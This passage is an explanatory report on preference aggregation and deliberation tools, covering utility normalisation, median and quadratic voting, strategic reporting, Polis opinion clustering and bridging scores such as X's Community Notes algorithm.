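Stretching avoids relying on the size of anyone's numbers. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for it. Everyone gets an equal say, and nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their ratings. But stretching assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so in the example a preference of one point counts as much as a preference of eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of one person who is happy with cheap food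 and another who is satisfied only by caviar. If each gets their favourite, stretching treats them as equally well off, which seems unfair to the person with modest tastes.

The result of stretching also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the organiser adds an option z, which persons 1 and 2 rate 0 and person 3 rates 5. The scale for persons 1 and 2 now runs from 0 to 6, so y gets 5/6 from each of them. The totals become 2 for x, 2.67 for y and 0.5 for z, so adding z has changed the winner from x to y, even though z had no chance of winning.

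Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, think this dependence can be desirable. They give the example of a choice between two options, x and y, for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, x wins by 4 to 1. They then add four imaginary options, one for each of the other children, in which that child dies. On this longer scale, one toy makes only a tiny difference, and y wins.

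Stretching provably follows from a few conditions. The group's preferences must be rational, respect unanimity and treat everyone alike. Arrow also assumed that the group's order of two options doesn't depend on preferences about unavailable options, or on which other options are available. Relaxing the first of Arrow's two assumptions leads to scales that cover every conceivable option, and relaxing the second leads to scales that cover only the available ones. The kindergarten case is a strong argument against using only the available options, since that would let the fifth child die. But with the wider scale, whoever decides what counts as conceivable can influence the result.

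Another approach is to look for a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from the case where an extra euro is worth the same to a person whatever else they have. If this holds for everyone, the euro can serve as a unit for all their preferences. They extend the idea to more abstract units, and find that several can fit the same group and generally produce different group rankings. For preferences over lotteries, adding up unstretched utilities, adding up stretched ones and multiplying utilities correspond to three different units. Most economists think comparing strength of feeling across people requires a value judgment from outside the data. When several units fit, choosing among them still requires such a judgment.

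An organiser can at least compute the majority result and both sums. If they agree, the choice of scale doesn't matter for that decision. If they disagree, the organiser has to defend a view about whose points are worth how much. (Later sections cover methods that give opposing groups equal weight, or give subgroups of experts different weights.)

### The mean, the median and honest reports

So far the three people have rated the options honestly. But if the sum of points decides, persons 1 and 2 can rate x at 10 and y at 0. Even if person 3 does the opposite, x now wins by 20 to 10. Once everyone rates their preferred option at 10 and the other at 0, adding up the points gives the same result as a majority vote and no longer reflects how strongly people feel.

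The same problem arises when a group chooses a number. Suppose five people set a budget, and their ideal amounts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60. The mean is 32 and the median is 30. If the last person reports 100 instead of 60, the mean rises to 40, closer to their ideal, but the median stays at 30.

Others can exaggerate too. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 100 and everyone keeps adjusting theirs. The three people with the lowest ideal values end up reporting 0 and the other two report 100, which gives a mean of 40. Nobody can then get a result they prefer by changing their own report, and all five reports are false.

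When the group uses the median, nobody gains by misreporting. The person who wants 60 is above the median of 30, so any other report above 30 changes nothing, and a report below 30 pulls the median further from 60. The people who want 10 and 20 can only push the median up, away from what they want. The person who wants 30 already has their ideal.

This argument requires single-peaked preferences, which means each person likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal. Suppose the person who wants 60 wants it for a swimming pool and thinks any smaller budget would be wasted, so their second choice is to spend as little as possible. They can report 0 instead, which lowers the median from 30 to 20, a result they prefer.

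When preferences are single-peaked along a shared line, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. The preferences in the first section's majority cycle therefore cannot be single-peaked, because each option is someone's last choice. Discussion may help people arrange the options along a shared line. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that experiments comparing people's preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with this idea, but says more evidence is needed.

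The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far each answer is from the middle. If the person who wants 60 had honestly needed 600, the median would still be 30. A group that uses the median gives up information about how strongly people feel in return for honest reports.

When a group divides a fixed budget among several projects, the median amounts can also fail to add up to the budget. If three people each give all the money to a different project, the median for every project is 0. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) describes a fix called the moving phantoms mechanism. It adds artificial participants and adjusts their votes so that the medians add up to the budget, while keeping the protection against misreporting.

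### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most choices can't be reduced to a position on a line. For these, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit in the 1970s that applies to any rule that picks exactly one winner for every possible combination of rankings. If at least three options can win, and no participant is a dictator who always gets their favourite of those options, then in some situations a participant can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

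In the first section's example of Borda's method, person 1 had an incentive to exaggerate, because they preferred the library and could make it win by moving the park to last place.

The theorem has some exceptions. Nobody has a reason to lie under majority voting between two options, or under the median rule when preferences are single-peaked. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that sometimes return several winners. Even when a lie would help, people may not find it, since they would need to know a lot about how others vote. For some rules, working out the best false ranking is NP-hard.

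Not every tactical vote is a problem. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore as a compromise. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call this sincere manipulation, because these voters really did prefer Gore to the likely winner, George W. Bush.

Median grades offer only partial protection. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that nobody can pull an option's median grade closer to their own grade by misreporting it. The incentive returns when the grades decide which option wins:

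| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Here y wins, although person 1 prefers x. If person 1 lowers their grade for y from 7 to 0, y's median falls to 3 and x wins.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people express strong preferences, but they have to pay to do so. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a version in which a group decides between two options and people buy votes for the one they prefer. The price is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and eight cost 64. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule under which each person's payment is shared equally among the others.

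The square is meant to make people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a win for their side is worth u to a participant, and one more vote changes the outcome with probability p. That vote is worth p × u. Since v votes cost v², the cost of a little more is 2v per vote, and the participant stops buying when

2v = p × u, or v = p × u / 2.

If p is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to their u. In the three-person example, person 3 would buy eight votes for every one that persons 1 and 2 each buy, so y would win by 8 to 2.

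Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, anyone for whom p × u exceeded the price would buy as many as possible, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v⁴, a person with eight times as much at stake would buy only twice as many.

In practice, p is not the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl study large groups in which each person's stake is drawn independently from a known distribution. Most people buy votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. But if the average stake favours one side, a rare person with an extreme stake on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl prove that the chance of such a person appearing in a group of N people shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the expected loss of total value approaches zero as the group grows. This offers little reassurance for small groups,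 such as a committee of five, and it assumes that everybody acts alone.

### Wealth, collusion and practical use

One objection is that rich people can buy more votes. The square reduces this advantage. As *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) notes, someone who commits 100 times as much money gets only 10 times as many votes. But a tenfold advantage is still large, and it reflects wealth as well as strength of feeling.

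The usual reply is to give everyone the same number of credits to spend across several questions. Suppose a person has 100 credits for two questions and cares about them in the ratio 4 to 3. If a vote is equally likely to matter on both, their best ballot is 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If each vote cost one credit, they should put all 100 on the first question. The quadratic price therefore still gives people a reason to reveal their priorities.

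Giving everyone equal credits stops richer people from having more influence, but it brings back the problem of comparing how strongly different people feel. With a single yes-or-no question, credits have no other use, so everyone should spend them all, and the result is an ordinary majority vote. With several questions, a person who cares deeply about all of them has no more influence than one who hardly cares about any, because equal credits are another way of scaling everyone's preferences to the same size.

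Collusion is a more serious problem, because a participant's first votes for a project use the fewest credits. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two participants who each care about a different project. With 100 credits, each can cast 10 votes for their own project. If both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. Fake accounts have a similar effect. One person who divides 100 credits among four accounts can cast 4 × √25 = 20 votes.

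Identity checks can stop fake accounts, but not agreements between real people. Georgescu and colleagues point out that some of these agreements would fail. If one person wants 10 votes on an issue and another wants none, casting 5 each cuts the total cost from 100 to 50. But the second person pays 25 for nothing, and would refuse without compensation. An agreement between supporters of two different projects does not have this problem, because both gain.

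Quadratic voting can also go wrong when people want the same thing but some know more about which option is better. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Benhaim and colleagues showed that the rising price can push better-informed participants towards abstaining, so the group does worse than it would with a constant price per vote.

Georgescu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that quadratic voting had found few real-life applications, so the case for it rests mostly on theory. Optimism, a blockchain project that pays for useful work after it is done, used quadratic voting in its first funding round, a mean in the second and medians in the third and fourth. Optimism may have had other reasons to change, so the switch doesn't show that quadratic voting failed.

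People seem to like expressing how strongly they feel. In a survey for *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents tried both ranking projects and dividing points among them. They rated dividing points 7.63 out of 10 for expressing their preferences, against 6.06 for ranking, and 75% preferred dividing points. But each extra unit of support for a project took the same number of points, and when asked about the general trade-off, respondents leaned towards a simple method over a more accurate but complex one. People may therefore be less willing to accept a method in which the points needed rise with the square of the support given than one with ordinary points.

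## Finding groups of like-minded participants

The riverside example gave the opinion groups in advance, but a real platform has to find them in the vote matrix. The best-known method is the one built into Polis, which Small and colleagues described in 2021:

1. Code the votes as numbers and fill the empty cells with each statement's average, as the first section described.
2. Leave out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.
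3. Reduce each participant's votes to two coordinates, which give a position on a map.
4. Move people who voted on few statements further from the centre of the map.
5. Divide the people on the map into two to five groups, and choose the number that separates them best.

The outline has hardly changed since, although some details have. Without the seven-vote rule, people who left early would clump together in the middle of the map, because nearly all their votes would be filled in with averages. Small and colleagues call the threshold of seven somewhat arbitrary, and it excludes many people. In the conversations Gelauff collected, about a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5% are known to have come back for a second. The current software also keeps people who have at some point answered every statement available to them, so a conversation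 with few statements doesn't exclude everybody.

### Principal components analysis

A conversation with 128 statements gives each participant 128 numbers, which nobody can draw. Principal components analysis (PCA) replaces them with a few scores that keep as much of the difference between participants as possible. It first subtracts each statement's average from all the votes on it, so that 0 means an average vote. It then gives each statement a weight w and adds up:

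score of participant i = w₁ × (vᵢ₁ − mean₁) + w₂ × (vᵢ₂ − mean₂) + …

The weights are those that spread the participants' scores as far as possible. Their squares must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone would increase the spread. This score is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum with the largest spread among those uncorrelated with the first. Polis uses the two scores as each participant's horizontal and vertical positions. Neither axis stands for a particular statement (University of Melbourne, *The Polis visualisation*).

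Suppose a town conversation has ten statements about cars, six about taxes and four about dogs. On each topic, half the participants agree with every statement and half disagree with every one, and people's views on one topic are unrelated to their views on the others. The first component then puts a weight of 1/√10, or about 0.32, on each car statement and 0 on everything else, so people score either +3.2 or −3.2. The second component similarly gives weight only to the tax statements. The two components capture 50% and 30% of the variance, and a map based on them leaves out the remaining 20%, which is the disagreement about dogs. Two people who disagree about all four dog statements but have the same views on cars and taxes are at the same point on the map, so no clustering of the map can separate them.

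Cars come first in this example only because they have the most statements. If participants submitted ten more statements about dogs, dogs would become the horizontal axis and taxes would drop off the map, even though nobody had changed their mind. Small and colleagues report that near-duplicate statements become more likely as a conversation grows, so this could easily happen in practice.

In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the first component captured 22% of the variance and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The map left out more than 70% of the variation in the votes. Much of that may have been individual quirks, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether it also included another line of conflict. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for binary data such as approvals, and that minimising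 lost variance doesn't guarantee a map that represents everyone fairly.

### Correcting the positions of people who voted little

A filled-in vote equals the average, so it adds 0 to a participant's score. Someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements will therefore land about a quarter as far from the centre as a person with the same views who has voted on all of them. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's position by

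√(C / Cₚ),

where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who answered a quarter, the factor is √4 = 2, which brings them halfway out. Multiplying by C/Cₚ would bring them all the way, but Small and colleagues found that this made too much of people's first few votes.

Distance from the centre still depends partly on how much someone voted, so a person near the middle of the map may be a moderate or may just have left early. The correction also magnifies noise, by a factor of 4.3 for someone who voted on seven of 128 statements. Small and colleagues warn that it may overcorrect, because participants tend to see the statements with large weights first. They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as voted on, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

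Grossi's more basic objection is that filling in votes attributes views to people who never expressed them. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says in *Sparse Matrix* that unseen statements don't prevent Polis's algorithms from finding patterns. That seems right for strong patterns, but some individuals may still end up in the wrong group.

### K-means and the silhouette score

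Polis finds groups on the map using k-means, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Clustering Algorithms* still lists as Polis's primary method. The analyst picks a number of groups, k, and places k centres on the map. The algorithm assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

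In a small example, five people are at positions 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 on a line, and the two centres start at 0 and 1. In the first round, the person at 0 forms one group and the other four form the second, so the centres move to 0 and 4.75. The person at 1 is now closer to the first centre and switches groups. The centres move to 0.5 and 6, and nobody switches again.

Each round reduces the sum of squared distances from participants to their centres, but the result can depend on where the centres start. The usual remedy is to try many starts. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) clustered ratings from citizens' assemblies from 30 random starts and kept the result with the smallest sum. Polis has to update its map while people vote, so it starts from the previous result instead. It also condenses the participants into up to 100 small clusters, mainly to send less data to people's browsers, and then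 groups those clusters.

The silhouette score helps to choose k. For each participant, let a be the average distance to the other members of their own group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

which is close to 1 for someone well inside a group and close to 0 for someone on a border. For the person at position 1, a is 1 and b is (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5, so s is 0.8. The average over all five people is 0.78, and no division into three groups scores above 0.44, so two groups win. Polis makes this comparison for k from 2 to 5. To stop the display from flickering, a new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

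The silhouette score is undefined for a single group, so this procedure never tests whether there are any groups. If people are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives a score of about 0.63, and cutting it into thirds gives 0.59. Polis would then report two groups, and people just either side of the cut would be in different groups despite having almost identical views.

Other rules, such as the gap statistic, can return a single group. The gap statistic compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data with no clusters. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) applied it to votes in participatory budgeting elections, where residents decide how to spend public money, and found between one and seven clusters. Organisers should run a test of this kind before announcing that the public is divided into camps.

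Grossi also points out that k-means can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from them, because it minimises the total squared distance across the whole population. "Fair clustering" methods use other objectives.

### Statements typical of a group

A cloud of dots means little until someone can tell what the people in it think. Polis therefore looks for statements that a group's members agree with more often than everyone else does. For group g and statement c, it first estimates the chance that a member agrees:

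P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agree with c) / (2 + number in g who voted on c)

It then divides by the same estimate for everyone outside the group:

R(g, c) = P(g, c) / P(outside g, c)

Polis does the same for disagree votes. Only real votes count here, so the filled-in ones affect a group's typical statements only through who is in the group. For the riverside road, if residents who didn't approve a statement count as disagreeing with it, the agree votes give:

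| Statement | P in group 1 | P in group 2 | R for group 1 | R for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "close it to cars permanently" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 41.3 | 0.02 |
| B "close it at weekends" | 0.94 | 0.17 | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| C "build a separate cycle lane" | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| D "keep it open on weekdays" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 60.5 |
| E "close it on summer evenings" | 0.94 | 0.12 | 7.9 | 0.13 |

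Statement A is most typical of group 1 and D of group 2. The added 1 and 2 are called pseudocounts. Without them, the ratio for A would require dividing by zero, since nobody in group 2 approves it. They also keep R from being extreme when few people have voted. If one member of a group agrees with a new statement and one outsider disagrees, the estimates are 2/3 and 1/3, so R is only 2.

Polis multiplies R by a test statistic for the difference between the two shares, so a large difference based on many votes ranks above one based on a few. According to its *API Reference*, Red Dwarf, an open-source Python library that reproduces the Polis calculations, picks up to five statements per group that are significant at 90% confidence, starting with the best one that the group agrees with. If no statement qualifies, it still returns the best of the rest, so a group's "typical" statement may hardly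 distinguish it from other groups.

Even the significant statements deserve some caution, because the test treats the groups as if they had been known in advance. In fact, k-means built them by separating people who voted differently. If opinions were spread evenly, with no distinct groups, splitting the participants in half by opinion would still produce statements on which the halves differ significantly. A list of typical statements therefore helps to interpret the groups, but can't confirm that they exist.

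Statement C, which more than half of each group supports, is typical of neither. Polis ranks statements with shared support separately, using a group-aware consensus score explained in the next section.

### Which statement a participant sees next

The first section described how the weighted lottery that picks each participant's next statement favours popular ones. The full weight, as Gelauff reconstructed it from the source code, is

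weight = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received. The shares of agree votes (a) and passes (p) include the same pseudocounts as above. E, the statement's "extremity", is the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary participant whose only vote is to agree with that statement. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes.

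A new statement has a = p = 1/2. If E is 0, its weight is (0.5 × 0.5 × 9)² = 5.1. A statement with ten agree and ten disagree votes has a weight of about 0.5, so the new one is ten times as likely to be shown. If the first three people pass on a new statement, its weight falls to about 0.06, an eightieth of what it was, and few others may ever see it. People often pass because a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* describes a debate about whether experts' statements also lose weight because they use technical language.

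There is a good argument for using earlier votes to choose which statements to show. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne, Procaccia, Tucker-Foltz and Wüthrich, 2023) proves that methods which don't adapt in this way need an impractical number of votes to guarantee fair representation. The particular formula in Polis is harder to justify because it creates a feedback loop, in which statements that stand out on the current map get more votes, which then shape the map. The bug mentioned in the first section temporarily switched the weights off, and Gelauff suggests using this natural experiment to measure the effect of the weighting.

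Extremity is also easy to misread. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* describes the favoured statements as those with higher variance, which it equates with being more divisive. The formula, however, uses position on the map. In the town conversation, each dog statement splits participants 50 to 50, which is the highest variance possible if nobody passes. Yet its extremity is 0, because the dispute about dogs is not on the map. The car and tax statements have the same variance but a positive extremity. Anyone looking for contested statements should therefore check the actual split of votes, and not rely on how far a statement lies from the centre. (The divisiveness measure in the section on disagreement is different again, and uses no map.)

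### How stable the groups are

Reports on Polis conversations often begin with the number of groups. Gelauff tested that number for 112 conversations by recomputing it from the final votes, using the same range of possible group numbers but not the history of earlier updates.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
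| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two numbers were the same in 70 of the 112 conversations. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in nine. The more likely cause is that Polis starts each update from the last one, so the order in which votes arrived can affect the final result. Random starting points don't seem to be the reason, since repeated runs with different ones gave identical groupings 97.8% of the time. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. But two reasonable calculations gave different numbers in more than a third of the conversations, so neither supports a conclusion as strong as "the public falls into three groups".

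Groups found in small conversations need to be interpreted with particular care. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* reports five groups for the vTaiwan conversation on AI regulation, which had 104 online participants. That is an average of about 21 people per group, so a few late voters might well have changed the groups.

Gelauff also tried to reproduce who belonged to which group, but could not do so meaningfully. The exported files contain only the final state, not the earlier ones, and the code had several bugs. An outsider therefore can't check a published grouping from the published data. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. They need to remove the statements that moderators rejected, because the exported files still include votes on them. They should also check the signs of the votes, since Polis's internal database stores agree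 as −1 and disagree as +1, the reverse of the exported files.

The groups also depend on how the missing votes are filled in. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) compared methods for predicting missing votes on four consultations with almost 90,000 participants and a million votes in 22 languages. They grouped the participants who had cast at least ten votes, filled in the missing votes, and grouped the same people again. They then compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the groupings agree on whether two participants belong together, corrected for agreement by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

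Methods that predicted individual votes about equally well differed substantially in how well they preserved the structure of opinion. Accuracy can hide large errors because it averages over all votes. Lequeu and colleagues give an example in which 75% of the predictions are right, but predicted approval of one popular statement is 40% when actual approval is 80%. They also describe two groups with opposite views on two statements. A model that predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups is equally wrong about each group, so it passes a standard fairness test even though its predictions show no disagreement between them.

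Filling empty cells with the statement's average vote has a similar effect. If half the participants agree with a statement, half disagree, and each person has a one in four chance of seeing it, the two halves' average votes shrink from +1 and −1 to about +0.25 and −0.25. A high adjusted Rand index shows only that people stayed in similar groups after the gaps were filled. It doesn't prove that the groups are good, since the first grouping also rests on an incomplete matrix.

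### Other ways to draw the map

*Opinion Groups*, by The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says there is no one right way to detect groups. It calls k-means "very limited" in the patterns it can find, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret. The project says it is unlikely to add newer methods to the live system without careful thought about the trade-offs.

For analysis after a conversation has ended, The Computational Democracy Project lists two alternatives. UMAP links each participant to those with the most similar votes and draws a map that keeps linked people close together. It can follow curved patterns that PCA flattens. Its main limitation, according to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), is that it doesn't preserve density, so participants packed tightly together on the map may not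 have voted very similarly. The Leiden algorithm works without a map, on a network of participants linked by similar votes. It looks for sets of people with more links among themselves than would be expected by chance. This avoids missing a dispute that doesn't fit into two dimensions, but the analyst has to decide how similar two people's votes must be for them to count as linked.

Red Dwarf offers PaCMAP and LocalMAP, which, like UMAP, are designed to keep similar people close together. It also offers HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and can leave people between them without a group. By August 2026, Red Dwarf was computing the opinion groups for two other platforms: Agora, whose developers sponsor the library, and Voxit, which is used in Finland.

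There is little evidence so far about which of these methods finds more meaningful groups in real conversations. An organiser can at least run two of them on the same votes and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the results. Groups that appear under both are less likely to be artefacts of the method, although the same missing votes could still distort both results.

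## Scoring statements by support across opposing groups

Once an organiser knows the opinion groups, they can look for statements that several of them support. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses the word bridging for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Software can't observe understanding or trust directly, so most systems measure approval from groups that would normally disagree, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) calls diverse approval. A bridging score is high only for statements with such approval. The Australian policy forum YourView ranked contributions this way in 2012, and Polis and the social network X later developed their own versions.

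### The lowest approval rate and the product of rates

The simplest bridging score is a statement's lowest approval rate in any group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the approval rates in the groups, then

minimum-approval score = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …

Polis multiplies the rates instead, and calls the result group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = P₁ × P₂ × …

Each P is the smoothed approval rate from the previous section. The table applies both scores to the riverside road, using unsmoothed rates to keep the arithmetic simple.

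| Statement | Total approvals | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "close it to cars permanently" | 60 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B "close it at weekends" | 63 | 95% | 15% | 15% | 0.14 |
| C "build a separate cycle lane" | 57 | 55% | 60% | 55% | 0.33 |
| D "keep it open on weekdays" | 40 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| E "close it on summer evenings" | 61 | 95% | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |

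The cycle lane wins on both scores, although it is only fourth by total approval. It is the one statement that more than half of each group approves. B and E come next, a long way behind. D scores zero even though everyone in group 2 approves it, because nobody in group 1 does. (With smoothing, A gets 0.023 and D gets 0.016. A is slightly ahead because 40 refusals are weaker evidence of total rejection than 60.)

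The lowest approval rate and the product of the rates can rank statements differently. Suppose one statement has 50% approval in both groups, and another has 40% in one group and 90% in the other. The first has the higher lowest rate (50% to 40%), but the second has the higher product (0.36 to 0.25). With the product, high approval in one group can partly make up for low approval in another, but never for zero approval. The difference seems to be small in practice. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that the two scores track each other closely in Polis conversations with two groups.

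### Equal weight for groups of unequal size

Neither score depends on group size. If group 2 had only four members with the same approval rates, every score in the table would stay the same. Small and colleagues present this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, but it also lets a small group pull down the score of a statement that almost everyone supports. If 20 people in a conversation of 1,000 form a group and all reject a statement, its lowest approval rate is zero, even if 98% of participants approve of it. That may be reasonable if the 20 are the only people who live on the road, but it is harder to defend if they are friends who voted alike on purpose.

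The scores also depend on how the algorithm divides people into groups. Suppose it had split group 2 into the 24 people who approve the cycle lane and the 16 who don't. The lowest approval rate for the cycle lane would then drop from 55% to zero, even though no one changed a vote. Gelauff's recalculation produced a different number of groups in more than a third of Polis conversations, so organisers should check whether their top statements still rank highest under a different grouping.

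Adding groups also lowers the product. A statement with 80% approval in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five, the same as the cycle lane. Scores are therefore not comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups.

The problem grows if an organiser defines groups by traits such as age, gender and religion as well as by the main conflict. Konya and colleagues warn that a statement may have support across the main conflict and still fail because of a low agreement rate in one demographic subgroup. That rate may also be wrong, because they had to predict many of the votes. They therefore also accepted statements that did well on a second score, taken from the platform X, that doesn't need groups.

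### The Community Notes model

Community Notes is a feature of X, formerly Twitter, that lets users write notes adding context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if it passes certain tests. When the pilot began in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group with one political view could reach that share by itself.

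Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced this rule. They worked at Twitter at the time. The algorithm treats "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is a global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is higher for generous raters.
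- fᵤ and fₙ are viewpoint factors, which place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, and serves as its score.

The algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the values that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, so people who tend to rate notes alike end up on the same side of the line. Unlike the Polis method, this doesn't require dividing people into groups.

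Suppose that μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, so that their intercepts are 0, and every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Two notes have ten ratings each:

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Share "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 9 of 9 say helpful | 0 of 1 say helpful | 90% |
| Note 2 | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 80% |

Under the old rule, X would have published note 1 but not note 2. In the new model, a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 0 reproduce all of note 1's ratings, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the rater at −1. The intercept is 0 because viewpoint explains all of the note's support. Both sides give note 2 an average rating of 0.8, so viewpoint explains none of its support, and the note has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.3.

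Notes that only one side has rated are harder to score. If ten people at +1 all call a note helpful, an intercept of 0.5 fits the ratings perfectly, but so does a factor of 0.5, or any mixture that adds up to 0.5. The algorithm chooses between these by minimising the sum of the squared errors and a penalty, which is 0.15 times each squared intercept plus 0.03 times each squared factor. Because the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts, the mixture with the smallest total penalty has a factor five times the size of the intercept, here about 0.42 and 0.08. The model therefore attributes support mostly to viewpoint unless ratings from the other side don't fit that explanation.

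A note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40, and as not helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or lower. Notes between these values have the status "needs more ratings". According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the current main algorithm also requires the note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The riverside road example shows why the limit on the factor matters. If group 1 is at −1 and group 2 at +1, and we ignore the penalties and any differences in generosity, a statement's score depends only on the plain average of its two approval rates. The averages are 57.5% for C, 55% for B, 52.5% for E, and 50% for A and D. The cycle lane (C) still ranks first, but narrowly, and A and D are close behind instead of at zero. The intercept alone lets strong support in one group compensate for rejection in the other. The limit on the factor excludes A and D, whose factors are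 −0.5 and 0.5.

The algorithm ran twice in the 2022 version. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filter is meant to keep out careless or malicious raters, but it may also remove people who often dissent for good reasons, which would make the remaining raters look more united than the public is.

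### Survey evidence for the new algorithm

Wojcik and colleagues tested the approach with surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. The new algorithm also chose notes with broader appeal, as a bridging score should. Republicans found them about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen in other ways, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

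A second survey, in April 2022, found a smaller effect of 26%. The first survey was also used to choose the best of several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. The second included weaker notes that didn't qualify for publication. The real effect of published notes may therefore lie between the two figures. Twitter also ran an experiment on its live service, in which people who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the post.

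### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps updating a note's score as ratings arrive, and fixes its status only two weeks after it was written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes (10%), but 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and were no longer shown.

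Some reversals are likely because X displays a note soon after its score crosses the threshold, so it will sometimes pick notes whose first few ratings happened to be unusually good. But display also changes who rates a note and how. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before and after display, and used past ratings to identify raters whose views were similar or opposed to those of the note's author. The number of ratings rose by 39% after display, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters with similar views became more favourable, and those with opposed views became less favourable.

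When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposed raters, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that polarised rating, more than poor quality, makes notes disappear. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because removing a note's harshest critics raises its score whether or not they were right, and a bridging score is supposed to fall when the other side objects. The finding that opposed raters turned against even notes that cited high-quality sources is stronger evidence. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear than other notes, so the verdicts seem least stable on some of the subjects where people most need them.

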